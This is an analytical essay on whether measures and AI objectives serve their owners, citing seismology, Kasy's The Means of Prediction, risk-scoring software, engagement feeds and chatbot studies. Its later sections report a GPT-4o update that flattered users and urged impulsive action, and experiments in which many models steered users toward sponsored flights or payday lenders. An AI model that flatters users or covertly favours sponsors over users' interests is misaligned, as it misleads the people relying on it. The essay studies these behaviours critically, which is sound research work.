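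Early seismologists ranked earthquakes by intensity, meaning how strongly the ground shook and what the shaking did. The Rossi–Forel scale had ten levels, whose signs ranged from seismograph readings to "general panic" and "great disaster". One earthquake could have a different intensity in every town. Residents reported what they had noticed, and seismologists turned the reports into maps that helped to locate faults and plan safer building. The people at risk therefore helped to make a measure of what they cared about.

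But intensity never became a quantity that anyone could do arithmetic with. Nobody had grounds to say that the step from level III to level V was as large as the step from VII to IX. The signs also did not rise together, so the seismograph might indicate one level and the damage another for the same earthquake in the same place.

In 1935 the American seismologist Charles Richter published a scale that gave each earthquake a single number, its magnitude:

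M = log₁₀(A / A₀(d))

Here A is the largest swing on a seismograph at distance d from the epicentre, and A₀(d) is the swing that a standard shock would produce at the same distance. A swing 1,000 times the standard one gives a magnitude of 3, and a swing 10,000 times the standard one gives a magnitude of 4. Dividing by A₀(d) removes the effect of distance, so stations near and far should give the same magnitude. At first the scale worked only in Southern California, at distances up to about 600 kilometres. Richter and Beno Gutenberg extended it to the rest of the world by modelling how the earth's structure, the depth of the earthquake and the instrument affected the readings.

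Keiiti Aki later tied the measurement to the physical event. His seismic moment is the rigidity of the rock multiplied by the area of fault that slipped and the distance it slipped. Doubling the slip over the same area doubles the moment, so differences between values now had a clear meaning. Different instruments in different regions gave consistent results, and seismologists used the scale to discover new details of the earth's interior.

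They achieved this by changing what they measured. The seismic moment describes what happened on the fault, but a resident wants to know how hard the ground will shake under the house. One number per earthquake was of little use for mapping that risk, so in this century seismologists had to revive intensity scales based on ordinary people's reports.

Ohnesorge sees a dilemma in this history. Scientists often have to redefine something to quantify it properly, and the new version may no longer serve the people the old one served. Anyone who insists that measures must match stakeholders' values will therefore often have to give up on quantifying. Ohnesorge does not conclude that stakeholders are unimportant, and he says seismology is "surely no model". He hopes for a standard of legitimacy that lets researchers make unpopular choices as long as the scale serves people in the medium or long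 term, but he leaves that standard for others to work out.

One successful case can't show how often this conflict arises, and it is hard to know whether seismologists could have reached a quantitative scale another way. A more serious problem is that the effects of an earthquake share a cause, while the things grouped under most contested concepts do not. When seismologists stopped counting panics and fallen chimneys, they could still measure the slipping fault that had caused them and check one way of measuring it against another.

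Health need can be measured in part without relying on anyone's values. Doctors can test how well a kidney works, and the result may predict who will die without dialysis. But no kidney test can settle whether a patient with kidney failure needs help more than someone with severe depression. Merit in a job applicant depends more on values, because without an opinion about what the job is for, there is nothing to measure. An AI assistant's helpfulness also depends on what the user was trying to do. A working program may be very helpful to someone who needed it but no help to someone who wanted to learn to write it.

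Ohnesorge points out that scales of well-being have never passed the empirical tests that scales of temperature and electric current have passed. He takes this as a reason to doubt the participatory projects, but it also means that there is no successful science of well-being for participation to spoil. Where the evidence leaves a choice open, designers can't appeal to seismology to justify making it alone. If they say that technical reasons forced their definition of merit, they should be able to show the kind of agreement between independent measurements that seismologists could.

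### Three tests for capture

Each of these positions suggests a sign of capture to look for, though none gives an explicit test. One can ask whether the people affected could reasonably accept the measure, whether it fails at its own stated purpose, or whether its controller would have chosen differently if they had the opposite interest.

The acceptance test is the closest in spirit to Alexandrova and Fabian's work. Peasants whose lord had enlarged the bushel could not reasonably accept it, so the test correctly classifies the bushel as captured. It works less well when people accept a measure because they don't understand it, as many smokers accepted the tar readings. We could count the objections they would have raised if they had known the facts, but we would first have to establish that the readings were misleading, and the test doesn't do that. The test also classifies too many measures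 as captured. An exporting country could reasonably reject one method of carbon accounting and an importing country the other, so both methods would count as captured. So would a building code based only on magnitude, because residents could reasonably reject it even if the officials who wrote it had nothing to gain.

The stated-purpose test compares what a tool measures with what its owners claim it measures. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, argues that unfairness arises when a system measures something other than what its designers say it measures. In her example, an employer uses past salaries to measure the quality of employees, which carries old pay gaps between men and women into the new decision. A critic can object to this without disputing the employer's wish to reward quality. The AAA ratings on mortgage securities also fail this test, since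 they were supposed to mark very safe debts.

However, an owner can avoid the charge of capture by stating a narrow purpose. The tar readings accurately reported what the machine collected, and the railway could rename its figure "share of completed journeys under ten minutes late". It is better to judge a measure by the use its owner encourages, even if the stated purpose is narrower. This still doesn't settle cases that depend on words like "fair", because people deeply disagree about what they mean. Jacobs warns that a system that meets a narrow definition of fairness can make inequality worse, because the label makes unequal results look fair. The test also can't distinguish capture from honest failure, such as the railway's faulty sensors before anyone knew about them.

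The reversed-interest test deals with that problem because it is about the cause. Under this test, the railway's measure counts as captured once managers know about the sensors and leave them unrepaired. Real events occasionally come close to this test, as when Standard & Poor's began charging bond issuers and its ratings rose. The Kings River dispute, in which two agencies with opposed interests assessed the same river, also resembles the test, but the results may have differed because engineers who had spent their careers on irrigation understood its benefits better than those of flood control. Ruling this out would require giving the same engineers a stake in flood control and seeing whether their calculations changed. The contradictory results also don't show which agency was wrong, or whether both were.

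Even a clear result would not be enough by itself. Suppose a hospital publishes its death rate because the rate is low, and would have published its waiting times instead if the rate had been high. Self-interest explains the choice, but patients still learn something true if the hospital has calculated the rate properly. The test can also miss the influence of shared training. A psychiatrist with no stake in an asylum might have used the same diagnoses as its director because both had the same training. The narrow idea of capture does not answer Foucault's questions about where those diagnoses came from.

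The stated-purpose and reversed-interest tests work best together. Under the working definition, a measure is captured if it fails at the purpose for which people rely on it, the failure favours its controller, and the controller would have designed it differently with the opposite interest. People can reach that verdict about a measure that favours their own side. If the peasants had controlled the bushel and quietly shrunk it, someone who thought feudal dues were robbery might have been delighted, but would still have had to admit that the bushel no longer held what everyone thought it held.

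The acceptance test remains useful for complaints about justice, but these are not always complaints about capture. For example, a country that imports most of its goods and publishes only the emissions from its own territory would probably prefer to count emissions from the goods it consumes if it were a big exporter. Exporting countries may fairly object to the choice, but the figure is accurate as long as it is labelled "territory". If ministers present it as the total caused by their citizens' way of life, the figure is captured, and we can say so without first deciding who should pay for the carbon.

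## Whose interests does an AI system's objective function serve?

In *The Means of Prediction* (2025), the economist Maximilian Kasy argues that when AI harms people, the algorithm has usually worked as intended, but its objective function suits the people who control it and not the rest of society. He thinks the important conflicts are between people, rather than between humans and machines as in popular stories about AI. In his view, people want different things from these systems and mostly have no say in what the systems maximise.

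### Kasy's argument, premise by premise

Kasy's first premise is that every AI system maximises something measurable. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, gives a general formula for decisions such as hiring:

E[h(X) · (Y − c)]

Here X is what the employer knows about an applicant, h(X) is 1 if the rule hires that applicant and 0 if it doesn't, Y is the value of what the applicant would produce, and c is the wage. E[·] means the average over all applicants. At a wage of £30,000, the best rule hires an applicant whose predicted output is worth £32,000 and rejects one whose predicted output is worth £29,000. A rejected applicant adds zero to the formula, whether they find another job or lose their home.

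Kasy's next premise is that people disagree about what to maximise. At a Harvard Kennedy School event that Mert Geyiktepe wrote up, he used university admissions as an example. A university could admit the students likely to get the highest test scores, try to increase social mobility, or try to make up for historical injustices. An algorithm could optimise for any of these aims, and would probably admit different students under each. More data about the applicants would improve the predictions, but the university would still have to choose an aim.

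The last premise is that whoever controls the inputs to AI chooses the objective. Kasy lists these inputs as data, computing power, expertise and energy, and calls them "the means of prediction", after Marx's means of production.

For language models, these inputs cost so much that few organisations can compete. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, traces this to scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind fitted this one in 2022:

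L(N, D) = L₀ + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

L is the average error when the model predicts the next word, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and A and B are constants. L₀ is the error that remains however large N and D become. Halving the error due to limited model size takes nearly eight times as many adjustable values, and halving the error due to limited training text takes about twelve times as much text. OpenAI had raised $57.9 billion by February 2026, and Kasy says much of it went on computing power.

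Kasy's premise about inputs fits large language models better than it fits the screening tools and risk scores he also discusses. A bank can train a credit model on its own records with modest computing power, and an employer that rents hiring software may set the objective while owning few of the inputs. Kasy allows for this when he writes that, more generally, people with social power determine the objectives, in courts and schools as well as companies. That is probably true, but it is nearly circular, because being able to set the objectives is itself a form of power.

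### Failing at an objective and choosing a contested one

Suppose a social network wants its users to stay for years, but its software maximises this week's clicks by filling the feed with misleading headlines that soon drive people away. The company has an engineering problem and a good reason to fix it. Now suppose instead that posts which make people angry sell more advertising. Software that promotes those posts serves the company's interests, and the company would lose money if an engineer stopped it from doing so.

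Kasy calls failures like the misleading headlines optimisation errors, and he thinks debates about AI ethics focus on them too much. The angry posts result from a contested objective. The same is true when a hiring algorithm rules out applicants likely to have to care for relatives, or an insurer's algorithm screens out people likely to become chronically ill, if doing so raises profits. A rough way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether the owner would pay to get rid of the behaviour.

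In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. Direct alignment means that a system accomplishes its operator's goals. Social alignment also takes into account the system's effects on everyone else, including externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside the transaction. They treat both as real problems with different solutions. Direct alignment mostly needs more robust engineering, while social alignment needs rules for developers and operators, and new norms for the systems themselves.

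Kasy's argument also applies to language models, even though nobody programs them to serve a particular interest. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and can then produce propaganda as easily as recipes. Companies therefore have human annotators flag responses as helpful or harmless, and train the model further by rewarding responses that would earn good ratings. Low-paid workers in countries such as Kenya and Venezuela do much of this rating, using criteria that someone else has specified. According to Kasy, owners' values enter most explicitly at this stage.

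The book's example is Grok, the chatbot controlled by Elon Musk, which Kasy says began regularly producing far-right and antisemitic posts. The economist David Autor, in his review of the book, *Kasy, Maximilian. The Means of Prediction* (2026), notes that Musk blamed an engineering fault that made Grok too compliant with users' prompts, an explanation Autor plainly doesn't believe. But Kasy gives no evidence that human feedback caused the change, and an owner can also steer a finished model with standing written instructions, without retraining it. Grok illustrates how far a chatbot can shift while one person controls it, but it doesn't establish how Musk's values got into it.

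### The owner's choice and society's choice

Economists often compare a private decision with the decision of a social planner, an imaginary person who cares about everyone affected. Let π be a policy, meaning a way for the AI system to behave, and let Vᵢ(π) be what person i gains or loses under it. Then:

Owner: choose π to maximise V_owner(π)

Planner: choose π to maximise Σ ωᵢ Vᵢ(π)

The planner's sum is social welfare. Each ωᵢ is a welfare weight, which sets how much person i's gains and losses count. Choosing the weights is an ethical decision, and so is choosing whom to include. Kasy asks whether the sum should cover foreigners, future generations and animals.

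Suppose a social network can rank posts by how many clicks they will get (policy A) or by whether users will later say the posts were worth their time (policy B). The payoffs are invented, and every weight is 1.

| Policy | Owner | Users | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | −4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

The owner picks A, while the planner picks B. Better optimisation doesn't help and can make matters worse. Suppose the company's software selects A only 60% of the time and B otherwise. The owner's payoff then averages 4.2, and the total averages 4.6. If engineers improve the software until it always selects A, the owner's payoff rises to 5, but the total falls to 3.

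A planner would still prefer A if they gave the owner a large enough weight. If everybody else keeps a weight of 1, the owner's weight has to exceed 3, so that a pound for the owner counts for more than three pounds for anyone else. When a society keeps allowing policies like A, Kasy suggests working out which weights would justify them, and he treats those weights as a measure of who holds power.

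Choosing A is selfish, but it is not yet epistemic capture, because a feed labelled "most clicked" can be bad for society and still be accurate. If the company calls the same ranking "most relevant to you", and users trust it to find what matters to them, the ranking fails at the purpose the label encourages, and the company benefits. A company that profited from relevance instead of clicks would have ranked the posts differently. Kasy's argument explains why an owner would want to bend an AI system's results, but establishing epistemic capture also requires showing that people rely on those results and that the results mislead them.

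### When profit leads to the same choice

One objection is that a company that treats its users badly should lose them. Autor illustrates this with breakfast cereal, which needs no political theory because people who dislike a cereal stop buying it. The objection also applies to the example of policies A and B. If a rival offers B and users can switch, they will leave for a payoff of 4. The owner of A, left without users or revenue, will adopt B and accept a payoff of 3. Policy B is then best for both profit and social welfare.

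This works only if users can leave. On a social network, someone who moves alone loses contact with their friends. A rival feed worth 4 with their friends on it may be worth only 1 without them, so they stay with A. Kasy argues that companies deliberately create much of this obstacle. People can phone a friend who uses a different provider because phone networks connect to each other, and he sees no technical reason why social networks could not do the same.

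Users also have to know which policy they are getting. They can usually tell whether a program runs, but it is much harder to tell whether an assistant recommended a hotel because the hotel was good or because it paid a commission. Someone who uses the assistant to compare hotels may have no other way to check its recommendations. If the assistant is captured, they lose the information that would have led them to switch to a competing one.

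Even informed users who can switch will protect only themselves. If users in the example got 5 under A instead of 2, the total for A would be 6, still below B's 7, but users would prefer A as well. Competition would then push every company towards A, and the others would still lose 4. They could in principle pay the owner to switch to B, which would leave it only 2 worse off, but they may be millions of people who have never heard of each other.

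Kasy thinks machine learning produces such side effects almost by nature, because it learns patterns from some people and applies them to others. Suppose a health insurer offers patients a small payment for their records and guarantees differential privacy, which means that adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so a patient risks almost nothing by selling. But the insurer learns from all the records together which publicly visible traits predict a disease, and it raises premiums for everyone who has those traits, including people who refused to sell. Kasy considers individual data rights "toothless" against this kind of harm because each patient's control over their own data didn't prevent it.

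Recent theoretical work gives more reason for optimism about competition. According to *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), a user can do about as well with several misaligned AI systems as with one perfectly aligned system if some weighted average of the systems' goals comes close to the user's own. For example, a traveller might care equally about comfort and price. If one assistant puts 80% of the weight on comfort and another puts 80% on price, an equal mix of the two matches the traveller's goals. But if both assistants also favour the same hotel chain, no mix removes that bias. In tests on film recommendations and ethical judgements, mixing varied artificial goals soon produced a good match, even when no single goal was close. These goals came from varying a prompt, though, whereas real companies may all earn money in the same way and so share a bias.

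*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) defines a stricter condition, Strong Market Alignment, which holds when each provider's payoff is roughly a weighted sum of its users' payoffs, with no negative weights. The original example violates it, because moving from B to A raises the owner's payoff by 2 and lowers the users' by 2. Both conditions consider only users, so a market could satisfy them and still harm people who aren't users.

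### Regulating an algorithm that somebody else designs

If competition fails, a government can try to regulate the owner. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) model a regulator who oversees private decision-makers, such as employers choosing among applicants, and assume that some of these decision-makers discriminate.

They first ask how a social planner would run the hiring herself. She would predict productivity as accurately as she could, using all the data that helps, even from biased records. Her concern for equality would affect only the hiring threshold. If she gave a disadvantaged group a weight of 1.25, an applicant from that group with a predicted productivity of 80 would rank level with one from the other group at 100.

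A discriminating employer uses weights too, but in the other direction. With a weight of 0.8 on the disadvantaged group, an applicant who scores 100 counts as 80 and loses to a favoured applicant who scores 85. The regulator can forbid the employer to consider group membership, but this gives the employer a reason to use anything that reveals it indirectly, such as a postcode. Banning postcodes as well might throw away useful information, because some employers may have found that people who live nearby stay longer. The regulator knows neither which employers discriminate nor which characteristics predict productivity. In the model, some discrimination therefore survives whenever prejudice is strong enough to change how employers rank applicants.

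Algorithms can make discrimination easier to regulate. If employers must disclose their data, their training procedure and the rule that turns predictions into decisions, the regulator can see whether postcodes, for example, predict productivity. It can then allow only characteristics that predict productivity, and ban the use of group membership. Prejudiced employers have to make the same choices as everyone else, and discrimination in the model falls to zero. If employers disclose only the decision rule, discrimination persists, because the regulator can see that an employer uses postcodes but not whether it has a good reason.

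This result is encouraging, but it depends on the strong assumptions that audits reveal the truth perfectly, that the two groups do not differ on average once the relevant characteristics are known, and that the regulator wants exactly what an unprejudiced employer wants. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume agreement on the outcome to predict, and that in practice people may disagree about what makes a good employee. Kasy's complaint starts from this possible disagreement. An audit of the social network would confirm that policy A maximises profit, and if profit is the agreed outcome, the regulator has nothing to correct. Kasy and Rediet Abebe have made a related argument against common measures of fairness.

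### Systems that miss their owner's objective

Critics can also make the opposite objection, that Kasy trusts the machines too much, because his argument assumes that owners more or less get what they ask for. Juncheng Tao (2026), in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, replies that what a large neural network learns may diverge from its formal objective. A system trained to predict exam results might rely on accidental correlations that nobody would guess from its stated purpose. Publishing the objective, the code and even the network's parameters may still leave people unable to say why it made a particular decision.

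In a Stone Center (2025) interview, Kasy said he did not think we would ever face a machine like HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, because AI is "all about a number that some human picks". This is a weak answer because the trained system may not pursue that number in situations the training never covered, even though a person picked it to guide the training.

Kasy's own earlier work, *The Political Economy of AI*, gives another reason for doubt. He compares the designer of an AI system to an employer who pays for measured results. Teachers who are paid by their pupils' test scores teach to the test. An algorithm likewise leaves out consequences that nobody can measure, and this problem gets worse as the algorithm gets better at maximising what is measured. An employment agency that maximises the share of its proposed matches that end in a job may push people into work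 below their skills. If the agency wanted people to have good careers, it has failed by its own standards. Kasy adds that learning goals from human behaviour, which some researchers propose as a solution, cannot recover the parts of those goals that nobody can measure.

Suppose the social network aims for A, but its system behaves in a third way that yields 1 for the owner, 0 for users and −6 for others, a total of −5. Better engineering would help everybody, since A would raise the total to 3, though that is still 4 short of B. Engineers can make the system do what the owner wants, but society would still have to deal with what the owner wants. Korinek and Balwit's division into direct and social alignment accounts for both problems better than Kasy's tendency to treat talk of uncontrolled AI as a distraction that serves the industry.

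### Democratic control of objectives

Kasy's remedy is to give people affected by an AI system a say in what it maximises. He doesn't expect companies to do this voluntarily. Managers may have good intentions, but they work for firms that must make a profit, so ethics will count mainly where it prevents lawsuits, strikes or bad publicity. He therefore looks to people who can threaten those profits, including workers, consumers, journalists, judges and legislators. In the original example, any penalty above 2 on policy A makes B more profitable, so an owner who still maximises profit will choose B.

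In the longer run, Kasy wants laws to set up democratic control directly. In the Stone Center interview, he proposes that anyone who runs an automated decision system should first have to disclose its objective. Citizens' councils of randomly chosen people would then hear from all sides, debate the objective and perhaps make binding decisions about it. He cites Ireland, where about 100 randomly selected people discussed subjects such as abortion and marriage equality and recommended more liberal laws. He also likes liquid democracy, in which people can vote on an issue themselves or give their vote to anyone they trust, who can pass it on. These bodies could work at the level of a school, a workplace or a police department, where he expects less partisan fighting than in national politics.

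The disclosure step is harder than it looks. A company can state plainly that it maximises ad clicks, but a language model's objective depends on a great many human ratings, so a council couldn't learn much about how the model will behave from a one-sentence description. Partial disclosure also failed to reduce discrimination in Rambachan and colleagues' model. A council would need the data and the training procedure too, along with people who could interpret them.

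A council's membership also matters. In the version of the example where users get 5 under A, a council of users only would vote for A and leave the others with their loss of 4. A council that included the others would have to decide how much their loss counted, which means choosing the welfare weights. Voting does not guarantee good weights, since a majority can ignore a minority much as an owner can. Companies could also try to influence a council by supplying its experts. Kasy acknowledges that the book gives no detailed plan for these institutions. The Irish example suggests that ordinary people can handle difficult subjects, but those citizens made recommendations on questions of law, while Kasy's councils might give binding instructions to a company that operates in a hundred countries.

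At the Harvard event, the economist Dani Rodrik asked how competition with China affects the argument. Kasy answered that talk of beating China makes optional choices look necessary, and that redistributing control of AI within the United States would not endanger the country's position. Geyiktepe's summary includes no evidence for this. Kasy may be right about who controls the objectives, but a government that thinks it is in a race will worry about how long the councils take.

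### Autor's review

Reviewing the book in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, Autor largely agrees with Kasy. He finds it almost self-evident that the main conflicts over AI are between people, and he agrees that ordinary citizens can debate objectives without understanding neural networks, much as they can vote on who has right of way at a crossing without being car engineers. He expects more resistance to the remedy, because the current state of Western democracies will lead some readers to scoff at an appeal to representative democracy, though he notes that Kasy has more than elections in mind.

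Autor answers the cereal objection with Kasy's comparison to enclosure, the process by which English landowners turned common land into private property. For decades, people put writing, pictures and code online without payment, and hardly anyone imagined that companies would use it all to build commercial products. Autor sees this as a transfer of property that the contributors never agreed to, which makes AI different from an ordinary purchase. He argues that even though the material is still online for anyone to read, this means little to an illustrator or translator if a machine trained on their work takes their job. Enclosure also made farming more productive, and he thinks AI may bring vast benefits but distribute them just as badly.

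The comparison explains why people may have a claim on AI companies, but it does less to show that those companies will choose bad objectives. A company could pay for all its training data and still pick policy A, or take the data for free and pick B because it faces enough competition.

Autor also asks whether the argument is really about AI or about corporate power in general, and says that Kasy does not fully address this. Kasy does not seem to have replied, and his web page of articles and interviews about the book listed no reply in May 2026. Much of the argument applies to any company that can push costs onto outsiders, such as one whose factory pollutes the air. One difference is that the owner of an AI system has to put its objective into a form that a computer can use. A regulator could ask for the formula behind a hiring algorithm and compare it with what the employer tells applicants,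 but could not ask a cereal company for its aims in writing, because they are spread across thousands of decisions by its managers.

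## What happens to users and the public when a system maximises its owner's objective?

The table for the invented social network showed both the owner's gain and everyone else's loss. Real studies seldom measure both. Outside researchers can survey users or examine medical records, but companies hold the revenue figures, so most papers measure a harm and presume that the owner profited from it. This makes epistemic capture harder to judge, because the term applies only when the error favours the owner.

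### Predicted spending as a measure of health need

Many American hospitals and insurers offer extra care, such as a dedicated nurse and quicker appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, and commercial software helps decide who gets them by giving each patient a risk score. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues checked one widely used product against the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at a large teaching hospital.

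Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's costs for the following year about equally well for both groups. But the health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. Patients who couldn't get to a specialist cost less, so the software gave them lower scores.

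Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if equally sick patients had received equal scores, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. They calculated this ideal by swapping healthier White patients for sicker Black ones until the gap closed. They also trained new models on the same records, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when the model predicted spending and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illness.

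The company that made the software then repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. The company and the researchers tried a score that combined predicted health with predicted spending, which reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%.

Hospitals relied on the score and the maker controlled what it predicted, but it is much less clear that the error favoured the maker. Its customers included insurers, who want to find expensive patients because preventing a hospital stay saves money, so a score that predicts spending suits them. However, the study did not measure any profit from the bias. Non-profit and academic groups had built similar tools that also predicted spending, probably because every billing department already records it. The score looks like the railway's platform sensors before anybody knew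 about the fault, a convenient proxy with an honest bias. The maker's cooperation fits that reading, although a company that expects bad publicity has other reasons to cooperate. The bias would have been hard to call honest if the maker had kept selling the old score as a measure of need after 2019.

The records date from 2013 to 2015, so the numbers are old. Soon after the paper appeared, New York's regulators sent a letter telling UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the software, to stop using it unless the company could show that it did not discriminate. Under a 2024 federal rule, hospitals and insurers that take federal money had until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools. This duty falls on the organisations that use the tools, and they may not know what a vendor's score actually predicts.

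### Feeds that maximise engagement

Social networks rank posts by predicting what each user will click on, share or linger over. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's users wanted the tweets this method chose for them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each one, the top ten tweets from the ranked feed and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Each user saw the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like these.

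Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average), but liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Both differences are small. Ranked political tweets expressed much more anger than recent ones, by 0.75 standard deviations. Ranked tweets in general were also more hostile towards the other political side and left readers feeling worse about that side.

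There is some evidence that Twitter, as the owner, benefited. In its own randomised tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. More time usually means more advertising income, but the study did not measure revenue.

Twitter labelled its ranked feed "For You". If that is a claim about what users want to see, it was roughly true overall but false for politics. The mismatch on politics followed from the company's choice to maximise engagement, and the company benefited from the extra time users spent on the feed. So the political part of the feed arguably meets the working definition of epistemic capture, but only narrowly, and only if users took the label seriously.

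Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by what the user said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A company that ranked posts by users' stated wishes instead of engagement might therefore do little to improve relations between political opponents. However, the sample leaned young and Democratic, and users might have picked civil tweets from the other side if they had had more to choose from.

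It is also uncertain whether feeds change people for long. In 2020 Guess and colleagues moved thousands of Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their hostility towards the other political party didn't change significantly. The drop in time spent again suggests that ranking is profitable.

Two later experiments complicate this null result. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Showing users fewer hostile political posts warmed their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more of these posts cooled their feelings by a similar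 amount. The researchers used a browser extension, without X's permission, so the company could not influence the design.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which nearly 5,000 American users spent seven weeks on either a ranked or a chronological feed. People who switched from chronological to ranked became more active and moved towards conservative positions on several issues, such as the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Those who switched from ranked to chronological did not move in the opposite direction. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch. Guess and colleagues had only switched the ranking off, which may be why they found so little. But the 2023 experiment also showed no significant effect on hostility between the parties,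 which supports part of their null result.

Elon Musk owned the platform by 2023. The experiment measured an increase in activity, which benefited him. We can only infer that he also benefited from the shift in opinion, and the experiment can't show whether anyone designed the ranking to cause that shift.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models by rewarding responses that do well on several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.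 Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes this and other changes in the update together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But none of the tests that decided releases measured flattery, and the other scores looked good. OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users who tried the model liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

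Neither of OpenAI's posts states whether the update raised usage or revenue, so we can only presume from them that the company gained. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (*New York Times*, 2025) comes closer to a measurement. It reports that, according to four employees, users in the trial were more likely to return to the flattering version each day.

People relied on ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it had not fully recognised how many used it for deeply personal advice. Someone who asks whether to quit their job and is told the plan is brilliant has received bad evidence from a tool whose owner may benefit if the user enjoys the answer. But one rough test of a contested objective was whether the owner would pay to remove the behaviour, and OpenAI removed it within days, so the update looks mostly like an optimisation error.

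OpenAI's decision to release the model looks more like capture. In the railway office, managers published good figures and sent bad ones back for checking. OpenAI similarly let encouraging numbers outweigh its testers' doubts. If the testers had loved the model and the users had disliked it, the company would probably have kept working on it. OpenAI has since promised to block releases because of such doubts even when the numbers look good, which would remove this bias if it keeps the promise.

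### Chatbots with sponsors

Advertising gives a chatbot's owner a more obvious reason to skew its answers. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up an imaginary flight-booking site and gave 23 language models standing instructions that suggested, but did not require, favouring airlines that paid the site a commission. A user then asked for help choosing between a sponsored flight and a much cheaper one with a comparable schedule.

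Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the newest models, Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. The models recommended it more often to users whose messages suggested they were well off (64%) than to poorer ones (49%). If the sponsored flight costs $1,200, the other flight costs $600 and the commission is 10%, the site earns $120 from the sponsored flight and the user pays $600 more than necessary.

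*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on ten freely downloadable models and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. The replication also showed that such numbers are fragile. In an early run, one rate came out at 4.7% because the model judging the replies reached its word limit before giving a verdict.

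Maier and colleagues then tested a defence in which the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The rate fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the downloadable models and from 53% to zero in OpenAI's, so the models could evidently compare the flights fairly. But someone who asks for help and has no products to compare has no reason to request a table. In another test, the researchers told the models to promote payday lenders, and a user described being in financial distress. OpenAI's two models mentioned a lender in all 200 trials.

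Users also defend themselves only once they suspect something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so somebody choosing blindly would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot that either listed sponsored books first or actively tried to persuade people to choose them.

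| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

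The labels raised people's accuracy but didn't significantly reduce the share who chose a sponsored book, which suggests that disclosure may not be enough. It is less clear how much the participants lost, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were no worse on average than the others. Salvi and colleagues also offered everyone a dollar in exchange for their book, and people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely to keep theirs as people who had used the search page. After learning about the sponsorship, a further 5% or so in the persuasion groups gave up their book. But a real sponsor would often be selling something worse or more expensive than the alternative, as in the flight experiment.

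In both experiments, the researchers acted as the owner, writing the instructions and picking the sponsors at random. The experiments therefore show what an owner could do and that many models would follow such instructions, but not that any company has done it. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, and Maier and colleagues cite reports that advert sales reached an annual rate of about $100 million within six weeks. ChatGPT shows these adverts below the answer and separately from it. As long as advertisers have no influence on the answer, this is like a newspaper printing adverts beside its articles. Evidence of capture would have to show that the answers favour advertisers, which the published experiments do not test.

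### Chatbots that favour their makers

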